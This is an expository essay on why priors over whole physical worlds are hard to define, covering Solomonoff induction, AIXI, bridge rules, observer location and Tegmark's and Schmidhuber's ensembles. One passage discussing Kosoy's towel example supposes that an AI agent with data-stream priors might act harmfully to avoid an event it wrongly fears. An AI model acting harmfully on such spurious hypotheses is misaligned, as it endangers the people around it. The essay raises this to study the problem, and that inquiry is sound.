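# Formal obstacles to defining priors over objective physical worlds

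## What a prior over physical worlds is, and why anyone wants one

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each one a probability before any data arrive, and revises those probabilities as the data come in. The starting probabilities are the prior. In most formal work, each hypothesis is a rule for producing the reasoner's data, such as a coin with a certain bias or a process that emits a certain string of bits. In a prior over physical worlds, each hypothesis is instead a mathematical description of a whole physical world, called a world hypothesis, which does not specify which part of that world is anyone's observations. Researchers in AI theory have tried to construct such a prior and have met several separate obstacles.

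### Updating on data

Take a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides. Suppose the reasoner starts with probability 0.9 for the fair coin and 0.1 for the two-headed one, and then sees three heads in a row. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data, here 1/8 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

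- fair: 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.1125
- two-headed: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- total: 0.2125

The posterior, or probability after the update, is 0.1125/0.2125 ≈ 0.53 for the fair coin and about 0.47 for the other. To predict the next toss, the reasoner averages over both hypotheses and gets a probability of about 0.74 for heads.

We could read the likelihoods in this calculation directly from the coin's bias, because the bias is the probability of heads. A description of a physical world does not include a probability for each observation, and this causes much of the difficulty with world priors.

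The other inputs were the numbers 0.9 and 0.1. With two hypotheses, a reasoner can choose such numbers intuitively or split the probability evenly. Rathmanner and Hutter point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that an even split over infinitely many hypotheses gives each of them zero. Some hypotheses therefore have to get more than others. The best-known proposal goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 suggested favouring hypotheses with short descriptions.

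### The universal prior

A program, in this theory, is a finite string of bits that serves as input to a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has a description of that computer. The description length of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes the universal machine U output x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A thousand 9s in a row have a small description length, because a one-line loop prints them. For a typical random number of a thousand digits, no program does much better than spelling the digits out. (K also depends on the choice of universal machine, which turns out to matter a good deal for worlds.)

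The universal prior gives a program of n bits the weight 2^-n, so each extra bit halves the weight. It gives each output the total weight of the programs that produce it. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this weighting by treating all 2^L bit strings of some large length L as equally likely. A program that needs only n bits can be followed by any L − n bits of padding, so 2^(L−n) of the strings consist of that program plus padding, and its share of the total is 2^-n.

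The weights must add up to at most 1, so not every string can count as a program. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^-n, so if all of them were programs, the programs of each length would together weigh 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The programs must therefore be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights are 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Adding the string 11, which is the beginning of both 110 and 111, would raise the sum to 1.25.

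By Kraft's inequality, the weights of prefix-free programs sum to at most 1. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives a proof in a few lines. If a fair coin is tossed forever and the results are recorded as bits, the record begins with a particular n-bit program with probability 2^-n. No program is the beginning of another, so the record can begin with at most one of them. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities sum to at most 1. The sum can be less than 1 because some records never begin with a valid program. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) warns that the bound can fail if each padded version of a program is counted as a new program with its own weight, so the padding in Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation must not be counted this way.

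The prior can also be written as a weighted average of probability distributions instead of a sum over programs. One takes every probability distribution over data that a computer can approximate from below, gives each distribution ν the weight 2^-K(ν), and averages their predictions. For predicting sequences, the two versions agree up to a constant factor, according to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026).

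### Where the observations sit in the standard theory

Solomonoff built the universal prior to predict sequences, and *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes that problem in a way that makes its assumptions explicit. An environment is a machine with an output tape that only moves forward. The bits on the tape are the reasoner's observations, in order. To update, the reasoner discards every machine whose tape doesn't match the observations so far, then predicts the next bit from the weights of the remaining machines.

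This is a very strong theory of prediction. If the data come from any computable probability distribution, the reasoner's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter bound the total error along the way by K(μ) × ln 2, where μ is the true source. The reasoner learns simple sources faster than complicated ones.

But every hypothesis in the theory describes a stream of data. Rathmanner and Hutter write that universal induction considers "all possible worlds in a certain sense", and under their definitions a complete hypothesis is a probability distribution over observations. A program may simulate an entire galaxy, but it must output the reasoner's own bits in the right order. The format shared by all hypotheses therefore includes an observation channel, the part that determines what data the reasoner receives, so the reasoner never has to work out separately where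 in the galaxy its data come from.

Theories of agents that act inherit this format. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, adds an output channel for its actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player.

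More recent work loosens the separation between agent and environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls its hypotheses "universes", and each universe includes the agent as well as its surroundings, which may include other agents. Unlike AIXI, the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so its choices become evidence about what similar agents will do. But "universe" here covers much less than a physicist would mean by it, because formally it is still a probability distribution over one agent's history of actions and percepts, and someone has to specify in advance what those actions and percepts are.

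### Reasons for wanting worlds instead

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, starts from the fact that physics gives no observer a special role. The exact laws of quantum field theory and the exact state of the universe don't by themselves specify what a particular camera records. For a reasoner with a prior over data streams, the laws of physics therefore become a hypothesis only when combined with a bridge rule, which derives an observer's data from the state of the world. Kosoy and Appel expect the bridge rule to take more bits than the laws. The usual motive for a simplicity prior is that physicists have done well by preferring simple theories, but they judged simplicity by the laws alone, without counting a bridge rule.

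One could reply that none of this matters in practice. Rathmanner and Hutter hold that only predictions matter for making decisions, not the models behind them. If a prior over data streams predicts well, it may not matter that it has no place for physics as physicists write it.

An example Kosoy gives in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, addresses this reply directly because it concerns a prediction. Someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera, and for the first time every pixel goes black. Under one hypothesis, ordinary physics holds throughout. Under a second, ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and from then on the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has a different value. A physicist would find the second hypothesis absurd, but for a reasoner whose hypotheses are programs for its own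 data, it is just the first hypothesis plus a short clause, because "all pixels black" is about as simple an event as its data can contain.

If the clause takes 20 bits to write, the second hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first. The two predict exactly the same data until the first blackout, so years of ordinary experience don't change that ratio. But there are many such clauses, each with a different strange consequence, and Kosoy and Appel conclude that an AIXI-like agent would be highly uncertain about what follows any event that is simple in its data. "Highly" is a judgement, since the combined weight of the clauses depends on the machine. The convergence bound limits the total error the reasoner can expect to make, but not when the errors come or how much harm each one does. An agent that half expects a towel to change the laws of electromagnetism might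 do something harmful to avoid towels.

The same event is complicated to describe physically. Writing the exception into the laws in terms of fields and particles requires singling out this camera from everything else in the universe and defining what it means for its pixels to be dark. If that took 1,000 bits, the ratio would be 2^-1000 and the hypothesis could be ignored. The clause was short only because a data-stream hypothesis already contains the translation from physics to pixels, which the exception can reuse. So it would not help much to write down a world and then put the bridge rule into the same program, where the laws could refer to it. Kosoy and Appel similarly worry that once a hypothesis includes a rule translating physics into the things an agent values, making the fine-structure constant depend on whether all the paperclips are red adds little complexity.

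Their next argument concerns theories of origins. Evolution explains how there come to be creatures that can think about evolution, and this seems to count in its favour. With a prior over data streams it cannot count. Every hypothesis, by its format, delivers data to the reasoner, so the fact that the reasoner exists has likelihood 1 under all of them and moves nothing. With worlds there is room for an update. Take two worlds with equal priors, and let observers arise with probability 0.5 in one and 0.001 in the other. On the simplest way of doing the calculation, the existence of an observer raises the first world to 0.998. (Whether that is the right calculation is in dispute, especially when worlds differ in how many observers they hold.)

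Kosoy's further claim in the interview, that such an agent cannot reason at all about things that happened before it existed, seems too strong. The shortest program for a biologist's data might well compute several billion years of history before it prints the first bit, and the agent could learn from laboratory data that heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But it cannot give evolution any credit for explaining why the agent exists to receive the data.

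Soares adds that a Solomonoff reasoner handles every environment by being bigger than all of them, which is impossible for something that lives inside its environment. Suppose the reasoner considers only machines with descriptions under some length that run for at most t steps per observation. Running all those machines takes the reasoner more than t steps per observation. Any world that contains the reasoner then also takes more than t steps per observation, so the reasoner gives it probability zero. Changing from data streams to worlds does not solve this, because a reasoner inside a world still cannot compute the whole of it. Soares thinks any solution will need a theory of reasoning about computations too large to carry out.

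He also describes a game in which the boundary between the agent and its surroundings fails. The agent can take one prize from a box, or it can do a very heavy computation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent runs hot. The outcome therefore depends on the heat the agent gives off while thinking. An account in which the agent affects its surroundings only through its chosen actions cannot represent that heat.

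### Naturalized induction and the parts of a world prior

The problem of building a reasoner without this boundary is called "naturalized induction". In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger defines it as finding an algorithm that predicts accurately from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as made of the same physical stuff as everything else. Reasoners that keep the boundary, such as Solomonoff's, are called "Cartesian", after Descartes' division between mind and matter. Bensinger's list of subproblems includes choosing a formalism for hypotheses, deciding how exotic a physics it should be able to express, and finding reasonable priors for the link between the reasoner's internal states and the physical world. Soares also asks what it means for a machine to "embed" an algorithm, which is harder to answer than it sounds because a machine that computes a universe does not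 label the parts that are running the reasoner.

Naturalized induction is the larger problem, since it asks for a working reasoner and a way to score one. A prior over physical worlds is the part of it that concerns hypotheses and their weights, and it needs at least the following:

1. A mathematical object to stand for each world, and a decision about which of these objects to include.
2. A weight for each object, which requires a description language and may also involve a penalty for long running times.
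3. A way to find an observer in a world and read off that observer's data, since without one there are no likelihoods.
4. A rule for worlds with many observers, and for worlds with infinitely many.
5. A rule for which computations a world runs, and for whether running the same one twice counts twice, if observers are to be computations.

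## What mathematical object could stand for a physical world

A prior distributes probability over a set of objects. Computer scientists and physicists have represented whole worlds by very different objects, from a bare set of unlabelled states to a complete list of everything that happens.

### Histories, laws and structures

The most literal choice is a string that records every state of the universe in order. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) assumes that a universe moves in discrete time steps and that a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. A universe is then a string such as 1000,0100,0010, where commas separate successive states and the first state is the big bang. The string can be finite or infinite. Schmidhuber's later *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* uses the same kind of object for a universe's entire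 past and future.

Such a string determines every physical fact that the encoding covers, but it doesn't specify how to decode it. The state 1000 could describe a row of four cells or the number eight. The string also doesn't label any part of itself as a living thing, and Schmidhuber thinks that whether someone recognises life in it depends on the observer.

If the world has laws, a full history is mostly redundant. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each by the same rule applied to its own state and its neighbours' states. The rule and the initial state together determine the history, so they can replace it. This pair is usually far shorter than the string, and it separates laws from initial conditions, which the string does not. But it does not allow for chance. One remedy in Schmidhuber's later paper is to feed noise into the rule at every step. The world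 stays simple if a short program generates the noise, but each bit of truly random noise adds about a bit to the description.

A probability measure over trajectories describes chance events more briefly than a single trajectory does. It consists of a starting state and, for every state, the probabilities of the states that might follow. For a world with a thousand fair coin tosses, the measure needs only a short clause saying that the coins are fair, whereas a typical single trajectory needs a thousand extra bits to record the outcomes. But the measure doesn't determine which trajectory actually happened.

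The equation for the quantum state is short and deterministic, but the state alone does not define such a measure, because it has no preferred set of outcomes to sample from. For example, an electron's spin can be in a state that gives "up" or "down" with probability 1/2 each if measured vertically, and "right" with certainty if measured horizontally. The state yields probabilities only after someone chooses a measurement, and there is no observer outside the universe to choose one.

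*The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) proposes the most general object, a mathematical structure, which is a collection of abstract entities with relations between them. On this view, Newtonian gravity is a set of curves in a four-dimensional space, and general relativity is a curved four-dimensional space with fields that obey certain equations. Tegmark calls the words that connect a theory's equations to what people observe "baggage". Textbook quantum mechanics contains baggage because it states several postulates in plain English. A complete description of a world independent of humans should contain none, so the structure leaves out any account of what its parts look like to someone inside. The structure itself can also be hard to define. In 2007, Tegmark counted a fully rigorous definition of the standard model of particle physics among the open problems.

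At the other extreme, the physical half of a hypothesis in Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism is a finite set of states, with no geometry, time or laws. A set of sixteen states could belong to a four-cell automaton or to anything else with sixteen states. All the content comes from the other half, a joint belief about those states and the outputs of programs. Different hypotheses can use different sets. In a discussion of the framework, Kosoy suggested that a reformulation might be able to drop the set.

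### Worlds that compute the agent

None of these objects reserves a place for an agent. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, built one that does. They started from the usual picture of agent and environment as separate machines and removed the separation in two steps. They first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then overwrite them, while an outside computer still ran the code. Then they let the environment run the code too, so that the agent gets only as much computing time as its surroundings provide. The value of an agent becomes

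V(past) = Σ ρ(next | past) × [γ × u(past, next) + V(past, next)]

Here "past" is the sequence of contents of the agent's region of the world so far, and the sum runs over everything that region might contain next. The function ρ gives the probability of each possibility, u is the utility, and γ discounts later steps. The formula contains no separate actions or observations.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The agent begins as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 at each step while a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside may hit the heart, so a good initial square has to contain something that dodges them. After the first step, the boundary between agent and surroundings can blur or disappear. The formula tracks whatever part of the world the utility function depends on, which can be the whole environment.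 Orseau and Ring leave "Who is the agent?" as an open question.

They also admit that they lack insight into ρ, by which they mean the universe we live in. Soares thinks the framework is of little use for naturalized induction because ρ must already express our beliefs about the environment. That seems right, since a theory of world priors is supposed to supply ρ and this framework takes it as an input. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

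Their own paper examines a smaller change to AIXI. It keeps strings of data as hypotheses but puts the agent's actions in the string with its percepts, so one universal prior covers both. They prove that this "joint AIXI" can fail to learn an environment that only returns each action as the next percept. For some sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the true percepts falls towards zero. Each action now counts as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so odd actions can shift weight onto hypotheses that predict percepts badly. The actions in the proof are adversarial, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them. A standard way of normalising the prior also removes the failure for deterministic environments. Meulemans and colleagues add that joint AIXI's own interactions may fall outside the class of hypotheses it learns from. In any case, the hypotheses are still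 about one agent's data, so this way of embedding the agent doesn't give a prior over worlds.

### One world under many descriptions

Assigning weights to worlds requires a way to describe them, and the same world can usually be described in many ways. Suppose a world consists of three objects, and any two may be linked. If the objects have names, there are eight possible worlds: one with no links, three with one link, three with two, and one with all three. If the names mean nothing, only the number of links matters, so there are four. Weighting the eight descriptions equally gives the one-link world 3/8 and the unlinked world 1/8, while weighting the four structures equally gives each of them 1/4. Counting descriptions therefore favours worlds with little symmetry. With ten objects, a world with no symmetry has 3,628,800 named versions, while the unlinked world has one.

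Tegmark avoids this by defining a structure as the whole class of equivalent descriptions. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, notes that different programs might generate different representations of the same physical events, and assumes for simplicity that one representation predominates.

For finite structures and a universal prior, that assumption does little harm. A program needs extra bits to specify an arbitrary naming, so each of the millions of named versions gets correspondingly little weight. An algorithm can also convert every description of a finite structure into a standard one, so the total weight of all the descriptions is at most a constant times the weight of the standard one. The argument fails for infinite structures because no algorithm can decide in general whether two descriptions are of the same structure.

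Physics has redundancies beyond names. In electromagnetism, one can change the potentials in infinitely many ways without changing the electric and magnetic fields, and in general relativity one can change the coordinates. Tegmark classes both freedoms as redundant notation, though he acknowledges this is controversial. Someone has to decide which features of a model count as notation. For example, if we model space as a vector space, it has an origin, and a prior over such worlds treats the same galaxy in two places as two worlds. Modelling space as a metric space with real-number distances removes the origin but keeps a preferred unit of length, which physical space doesn't seem to have either.

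### Continuous worlds

Description length applies to finite strings, and a continuous world is not one. A particle's position in such a world is a real number. There are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many finite descriptions, so most positions have no finite description. Schmidhuber assumes that our universe's history has a finite description and ignores histories that have none. Tegmark encodes some infinite structures, including vector fields, as finite strings, but this works only where a finite rule generates the whole structure, and an arbitrary initial state has no such rule.

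The obvious alternative is to keep only n binary digits of each number. Ten particles with three position and three velocity coordinates each require 60 numbers. If the numbers follow no pattern, every extra digit of precision adds 60 bits and divides the world's weight by 2^60, although the world is supposed to be the same one. An eleventh particle adds 6n bits, which is 60 bits when n is 10 and 300 when n is 50, so the choice of n also determines how much less weight a world with eleven particles gets than a world with ten.

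Using a lattice or a cut-off also restricts the prior to certain kinds of physics. Soares accepts that the standard model currently seems computable to any finite precision, but points out that reality once looked Newtonian. He wants a set of possible worlds that is sure to contain the real one even if present physics is wrong, but doesn't know of one.

### Worlds described in different terms

In probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes. "The particle is in the left half of the box" is a set of states in a theory of particles, but in a theory that has only fields it isn't an event until someone translates it. Two hypotheses with different ontologies, meaning different basic things and states, therefore share no space of events. To compare them on the same evidence, a reasoner needs an event defined in both. Hypotheses about data streams meet this requirement automatically,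 because they all cover the same possible observations.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the same mismatch for goals. An agent might want to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms, and then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic. De Blanc's method applies to finite models in which the agent inputs a movement symbol, a hidden state changes, and the model outputs a sensor symbol. A computer searches for maps from the new states to the old and back that let each model simulate the other with as little error as possible.

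In the test case, the agent believes it stands in a corridor of four cells and then discovers a fifth. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. After ten runs of the search, the best map matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and sent the middle cell to each of the two old inner cells with probability about one half. A goal of standing at the right end therefore carries over to the new corridor.

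De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large ontologies. A more basic limitation for world priors is that the method relies on sensor and movement symbols that stay the same in both models. Without them, the mirror image of the map between the models would fit equally well, and the agent might go to the wrong end. World hypotheses share no such symbols, so Kosoy compares them by what they imply about which programs run and what those programs output.

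Soares gives a harder version of the problem, which is to measure the amount of diamond in a world specified only as a Turing machine. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the machine's internal states aren't labelled as atoms. If the physics is quantum, the match between those states and our idea of an atom may be convoluted. In 2015 he described the problem as open.

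### The missing likelihood

Suppose a prior overcame all these defects and gave sensible weights to well-defined worlds. When the reasoner receives data x, Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for each world W. But the evidence is "I see x", and W describes only physical states, so it does not assign a probability to that evidence.

Four cells, named A to D, form a ring. At each step, every cell takes its left-hand neighbour's previous value, with A copying D. One world starts with a single 1 and another with two 1s side by side.

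| Step | One-dot world (ABCD) | Two-dot world (ABCD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1100 |
| 2 | 0100 | 0110 |
| 3 | 0010 | 0011 |
| 4 | 0001 | 1001 |

The one-dot world has a single history with no chance in it. With the same physics, the observer's data are 0, 1, 0, 0 if they are the values of cell B, and 0, 0, 1, 0 if they are the values of cell C.

Suppose the two worlds have probability 1/2 each, and the reasoner sees 0 and then 1. At cell B, the one-dot world produces 0, 1 and the two-dot world produces 1, 1, so if the data come from B, the reasoner should be certain of the one-dot world. At cell C, the one-dot world produces 0, 0 and the two-dot world produces 0, 1, so if the data come from C, the reasoner should be certain of the two-dot world.

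Averaging over readings doesn't help unless some get more weight than others. A reading can be any function from the ring's 16 states to a bit, including "do A and C differ?", so there are 2^16 = 65,536 readings. The four states in the one-dot history are all different, so for any four-bit string, exactly 4,096 readings turn that history into that string. The same holds for the two-dot history. If every reading has equal weight, both worlds give every four-bit string probability 1/16. Both histories then repeat, so no amount of data could favour one world over the other.

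Adding chance to the physics would not give probabilities for what the reasoner sees. A measure over trajectories might give a probability of 0.3 that cell B holds a 1 at step 2, but that is not a probability that the reasoner sees a 1.

Schmidhuber writes an update of this kind using a function h, which equals 1 for histories that a particular observer inhabits and 0 for all others. The posterior of each inhabited history is then proportional to its prior. The algebra is correct, but Schmidhuber takes h as given, and computing h would require finding the observer in the string.

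Tegmark regards this as one of the most important questions in theoretical physics, because without an answer nobody can test a proposed theory of everything against observation. He hopes to derive the inside view from the structure alone, much as someone with a complete list of a car's atoms might work out how to drive it. He suggests starting with the structure's symmetries, which show which of its parts are interchangeable, but he doesn't claim to have a full answer. Tegmark could fairly object that the four cells in the ring example contain no observer, and that a world with brains offers far more to work with. Even in such a world, someone has to define which patterns count as brains and which physical quantities count as their data.

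### Ways to supply a likelihood

The choice among the four main repairs affects the answer. Suppose again that the two worlds have equal priors, and that the reasoner in the ring sees 0 twice in a row.

- One can add a bridge rule, so that each hypothesis becomes a world plus an instruction such as "read cell C". Under that instruction the one-dot world predicts 0, 0 and the two-dot world predicts 0, 1, so the posterior of the one-dot world is 1. The instruction takes bits to write, and it puts an observation channel back into the hypothesis.
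- One can sample an observer. If every cell counts as an observer and the reasoner is equally likely to be any of them, the data have probability 2/4 in the one-dot world, where C and D both hold 0, 0, and 1/4 in the two-dot world, where only D does. The posterior of the one-dot world is 2/3. Leuenberger does something similar with a long sequence of mental states, drawing a position in the sequence at random with simple positions favoured. Sampling requires a definition of an observer, and an equal chance for each is impossible if there are infinitely many.
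- One can condition on the fact that somebody has the data. Both worlds contain a cell that holds 0, 0, so both likelihoods are 1 and the posterior stays at 1/2. In a large and varied enough world somebody has any data one cares to name, and then no observation counts against it.
- One can ask which computations the world runs. Kosoy and Appel treat the agent as a program and ask on which inputs the universe executes it, so no hypothesis has to name a cell. The ring gives no posterior under this approach until someone specifies the agent's program and a criterion for when a sequence of physical states counts as running it.

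## Priors over all computable or all mathematical universes

A prior needs a set of worlds and a weight for each, whatever rule supplies the likelihoods. A list of candidate worlds drawn up by hand may leave out the real one. The ensemble approach instead includes every world in some very large class, such as all the universes a computer could generate, and weights them by a general rule.

### Running every program

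Schmidhuber imagines a programmer who wants to run all computable universes on one big computer. The programmer lists all possible programs and interleaves them, because if they ran one after another, a program that never stopped would keep the next one from starting. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second one of the steps that remain, and so on. Program 10 gets only one step in 1,024, but every moment of every computable universe is eventually computed. The inhabitants can't notice the delays, because their clocks are part of the computation.

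The interleaving program is very short, but most of the histories it generates have no short program of their own. Schmidhuber writes histories with three symbols (0, 1 and a comma), so there are 3^n histories of n symbols, but fewer than 3^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 symbols. Fewer than one history in 59,049 can therefore be compressed by more than ten symbols. He concludes that computing all universes takes less information than computing one arbitrary universe.

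Running every computable universe doesn't by itself give a reason to expect one over another. If all continuations of our history counted equally, the past would be no guide to the future, because almost all continuations are unrelated to the past. Schmidhuber therefore applies the universal prior to whole histories, so a history's weight is the chance that random input forms a program that prints it. By the coding theorem, the shortest program accounts for this chance up to a constant factor, however many longer programs print the same history. Our universe has been very regular so far, so a short program could have produced its past. Long programs that print the same past and then do something else have little weight, so we should expect the regularity to continue.

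### Worlds that need revision

In this construction, a machine can't change a symbol after printing it. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* drops that restriction. For example, a universe with simple laws might have noise that is 1 at step n if the nth program on some list eventually halts, and 0 if it runs forever. No machine can print this noise without revisions, because doing so would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. But a machine that can revise its output can start with 0 everywhere, run all the programs in parallel, and change a 0 to a 1 when the corresponding program halts. Every initial stretch of the noise eventually stops changing, although nobody can compute when. Schmidhuber calls a history describable if some finite program's output converges to it in this way.

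He compares three kinds of machine. Monotone machines never revise their output, enumerable output machines may revise it only if the new version comes later in alphabetical order, and general machines may revise it freely. More freedom to revise allows shorter descriptions, sometimes much shorter. The first n bits of the halting probability, which is the chance that a random program halts, take about n bits to describe on a monotone machine but only on the order of log n bits on an enumerable output machine. Some other strings need about n bits on an enumerable output machine but only on the order of log n bits on a general machine. No constant factor limits how much a world's weight can change from one kind of machine to another.

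For enumerable output machines, Schmidhuber proves that a history x whose shortest description has k bits gets a weight P(x) within these limits, where c is a constant:

2^-k < P(x) ≤ c × k² × 2^-k

If k is 1,000, then k² is about 2^20, so the weight is at most about c × 2^-980. He proves a similar upper bound for any prior that a general machine can approximate. Roughly, this is because at most 1,000 worlds can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so anyone who can describe the prior can single out any one of them with about ten extra bits. A world with no short description must therefore have a low weight under every prior that has a short description, even one designed to favour complicated worlds.

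Complicated worlds can still have a lot of weight together. A short program can read a random bit, print it and repeat forever. Almost every infinite history it produces is patternless and has zero weight on its own, but together these histories have the full weight of the program. Schmidhuber accepts that his result justifies Occam's razor only in part, because an observer still has some chance of living in a maximally complicated world.

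Widening the class of priors can also leave it with no universal prior. A prior is universal for a class if it belongs to the class and gives every world at least some fixed fraction of the weight that any other member gives it. A reasoner with a universal prior doesn't need to know which member of the class is right, because its weights are never lower than the right member's by more than a constant factor. Schmidhuber constructs a universal prior for the class that matches enumerable output machines by listing all the priors in that class and averaging them. For the wider class of all priors that a general machine can approximate, he reports a proof by Hutter that no universal prior exists.

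Suppose that P were universal for the wider class. Divide the worlds into blocks, with at least 2n worlds in block n. In each block, find the world with the least weight under P. A rival prior Q gives that world n times as much weight and gives the rest of the block nothing. The whole block has at least 2n times the smallest weight under P, so Q's total never exceeds P's, and Q is a legitimate prior. But Q exceeds P by a factor of n somewhere in block n, and n has no limit, so no fixed fraction works. (A machine can only approximate P, so the full proof changes its choice of world only when the estimates move by about a factor of two. The choices then settle, and a machine can approximate Q too.)

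General machines define a weighting, which is the probability that random input produces a given settled history. No machine can approximate this weighting, because no machine can compute which outputs will settle, even with unlimited revisions. Schmidhuber favours a much narrower option, a speed prior that also penalises worlds that take longer to compute.

### All mathematical structures

In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, Tegmark proposes an even larger ensemble, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, in the sense that any observers inside it find themselves in a real world. He sees no good explanation for why only some structures would exist physically. To predict an observation, he adds up, with equal weight, all the structures in which an observer has the given past and then makes that observation.

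Schmidhuber objects that these weights are impossible, since infinitely many structures can't all have the same positive probability. An alternative is to list the structures and find what fraction has some property as the list grows, but the result can depend on the order of the list. Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, illustrates this with the whole numbers. Half of them are even in their usual order, but the fraction of even numbers approaches 100 percent when they are sorted as text (1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on). Unlike whole numbers, separate universes have no natural order.

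The difficulty is worse for the class of all structures. A collection of any size counts as a structure, even with no relations among its members, so there are at least as many structures as there are sizes of infinite sets. In standard set theory, those sizes are too numerous to form a set, and standard probability theory defines probabilities only over a set. Even in a smaller but still uncountable set of structures, not every structure could have a positive weight. At most a thousand could have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, at most a million could have a weight of a millionth or more, and so on, so only countably many could have a positive weight.

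Tegmark later suggested that only computable structures exist, meaning those whose relations a computer can always evaluate in finitely many steps. Unlike in Schmidhuber's class, the computer need not generate the structure's history moment by moment. Each computable structure has a finite description, so there are only countably many, and a description of n bits can be given weight 2^-n. As *Parallel Universes* points out, such weights come from treating all infinite bit strings equally, not all structures.

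The restriction changes the original thesis. Tegmark concedes that it may sound like surrendering "the philosophical high ground", because it again privileges some structures over others. He guesses that the uncomputable ones were never properly defined. But nearly every successful theory in physics uses real numbers, and a typical real number takes infinitely many bits to specify, so the restriction also excludes the structures that physicists use. He considers replacing real numbers with algebraic numbers, which are solutions of polynomial equations. A computer can handle these exactly, but integrating an algebraic function can give one that isn't algebraic, which is a problem for the equations of classical physics. He also considers that the continuum may only approximate something discrete. No measurement in physics has gone much beyond 15 significant digits, so experiments don't rule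 this out.

Some critics say that the ensemble predicts nothing because it contains every imaginable universe, including some where water turns into wine. Tegmark replies that people can imagine many things that no mathematical structure matches, and that known physics already allows such miracles with tiny probabilities. He doubts that miracles could be common in a world regular enough for observers to evolve. But whether they are common across the whole ensemble depends on how its universes are weighted, which remains unspecified. He also argues that the lack of weights is not a proven defect of his ensemble in particular, because cosmologists haven't solved the corresponding problem for infinitely many observers within one universe. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that the ensemble has been refuted, but it still leaves the ensemble without weights.

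### Ensembles that contain too much

Tegmark argues for ensembles partly on the grounds that they are simple. He suggests that the present state of our observable universe might take 10^100 bits to describe. An infinite space in which every such state occurs somewhere might take only about 1,000 bits, and the ensemble of all mathematical structures takes none, because it has no free parameters. This is a problem for a prior that halves a world's weight for each extra bit, because the infinite space then outweighs a world containing only our observable universe by a factor of roughly 2^(10^100). If the likelihood only requires that somebody in the world has the reasoner's data, no observation can reduce that advantage.

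Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that theories of this kind can lose all their predictive power. His most extreme example comes from writing the whole numbers in binary, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and joining them into one string:

110111001011101111000…

Writing the binary numbers one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100, ...) produces an infinite string that contains every finite string of bits. A few lines of code can generate it, and its decimal version is called Champernowne's number. If a finite string can encode the history of our universe, the infinite string contains that history, and in that sense it is a perfect theory of everything. But it predicts nothing, because all strings of a given length occur in it equally often. Among the places where our data so far appear, the next bit is 0 half the time and 1 half the time.

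To make predictions, we have to know where in the string our history is. The history 1011 is the eleventh number in the list, and eleven in binary is 1011, so the address is the history itself. Some histories also appear earlier, across the boundary between two numbers, but this can't shorten the address much in general. There are only 2^m addresses of m bits, so most longer histories can't have an address that short. If our history has a short program, that program also gives a short description of the address, but then the program already serves as a theory and the string adds nothing.

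Hutter applies the same argument to Schmidhuber's ensemble. The program that runs all programs needs an instruction to pick out the one that computes our universe, and that instruction amounts to an ordinary physical theory. The combination is only a constant number of bits longer than the ordinary theory, so it is nearly as good but no better. Similarly, Smolin's proposal that black holes produce new universes with different properties explains why some universe has our constants, but it gives little information about their values until someone specifies which universe is ours.

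A theory that describes a larger world isn't always worse. When astronomers moved the Sun to the centre, they had to specify which planet we live on, but they gained much more than they lost. Hutter therefore adds the length of a program that locates the observer to the length of the theory. Schmidhuber's ensemble can make predictions without such a program only because the universal prior gives its members very unequal weights.

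### Belief and amount of existence

A weight of 1/4 on a world could be a degree of belief, in which case only one world is real and the reasoner gives a probability of 1/4 to its being this one. The weight could also be an amount of existence, so that all the worlds are real and this one makes up a quarter of the total.

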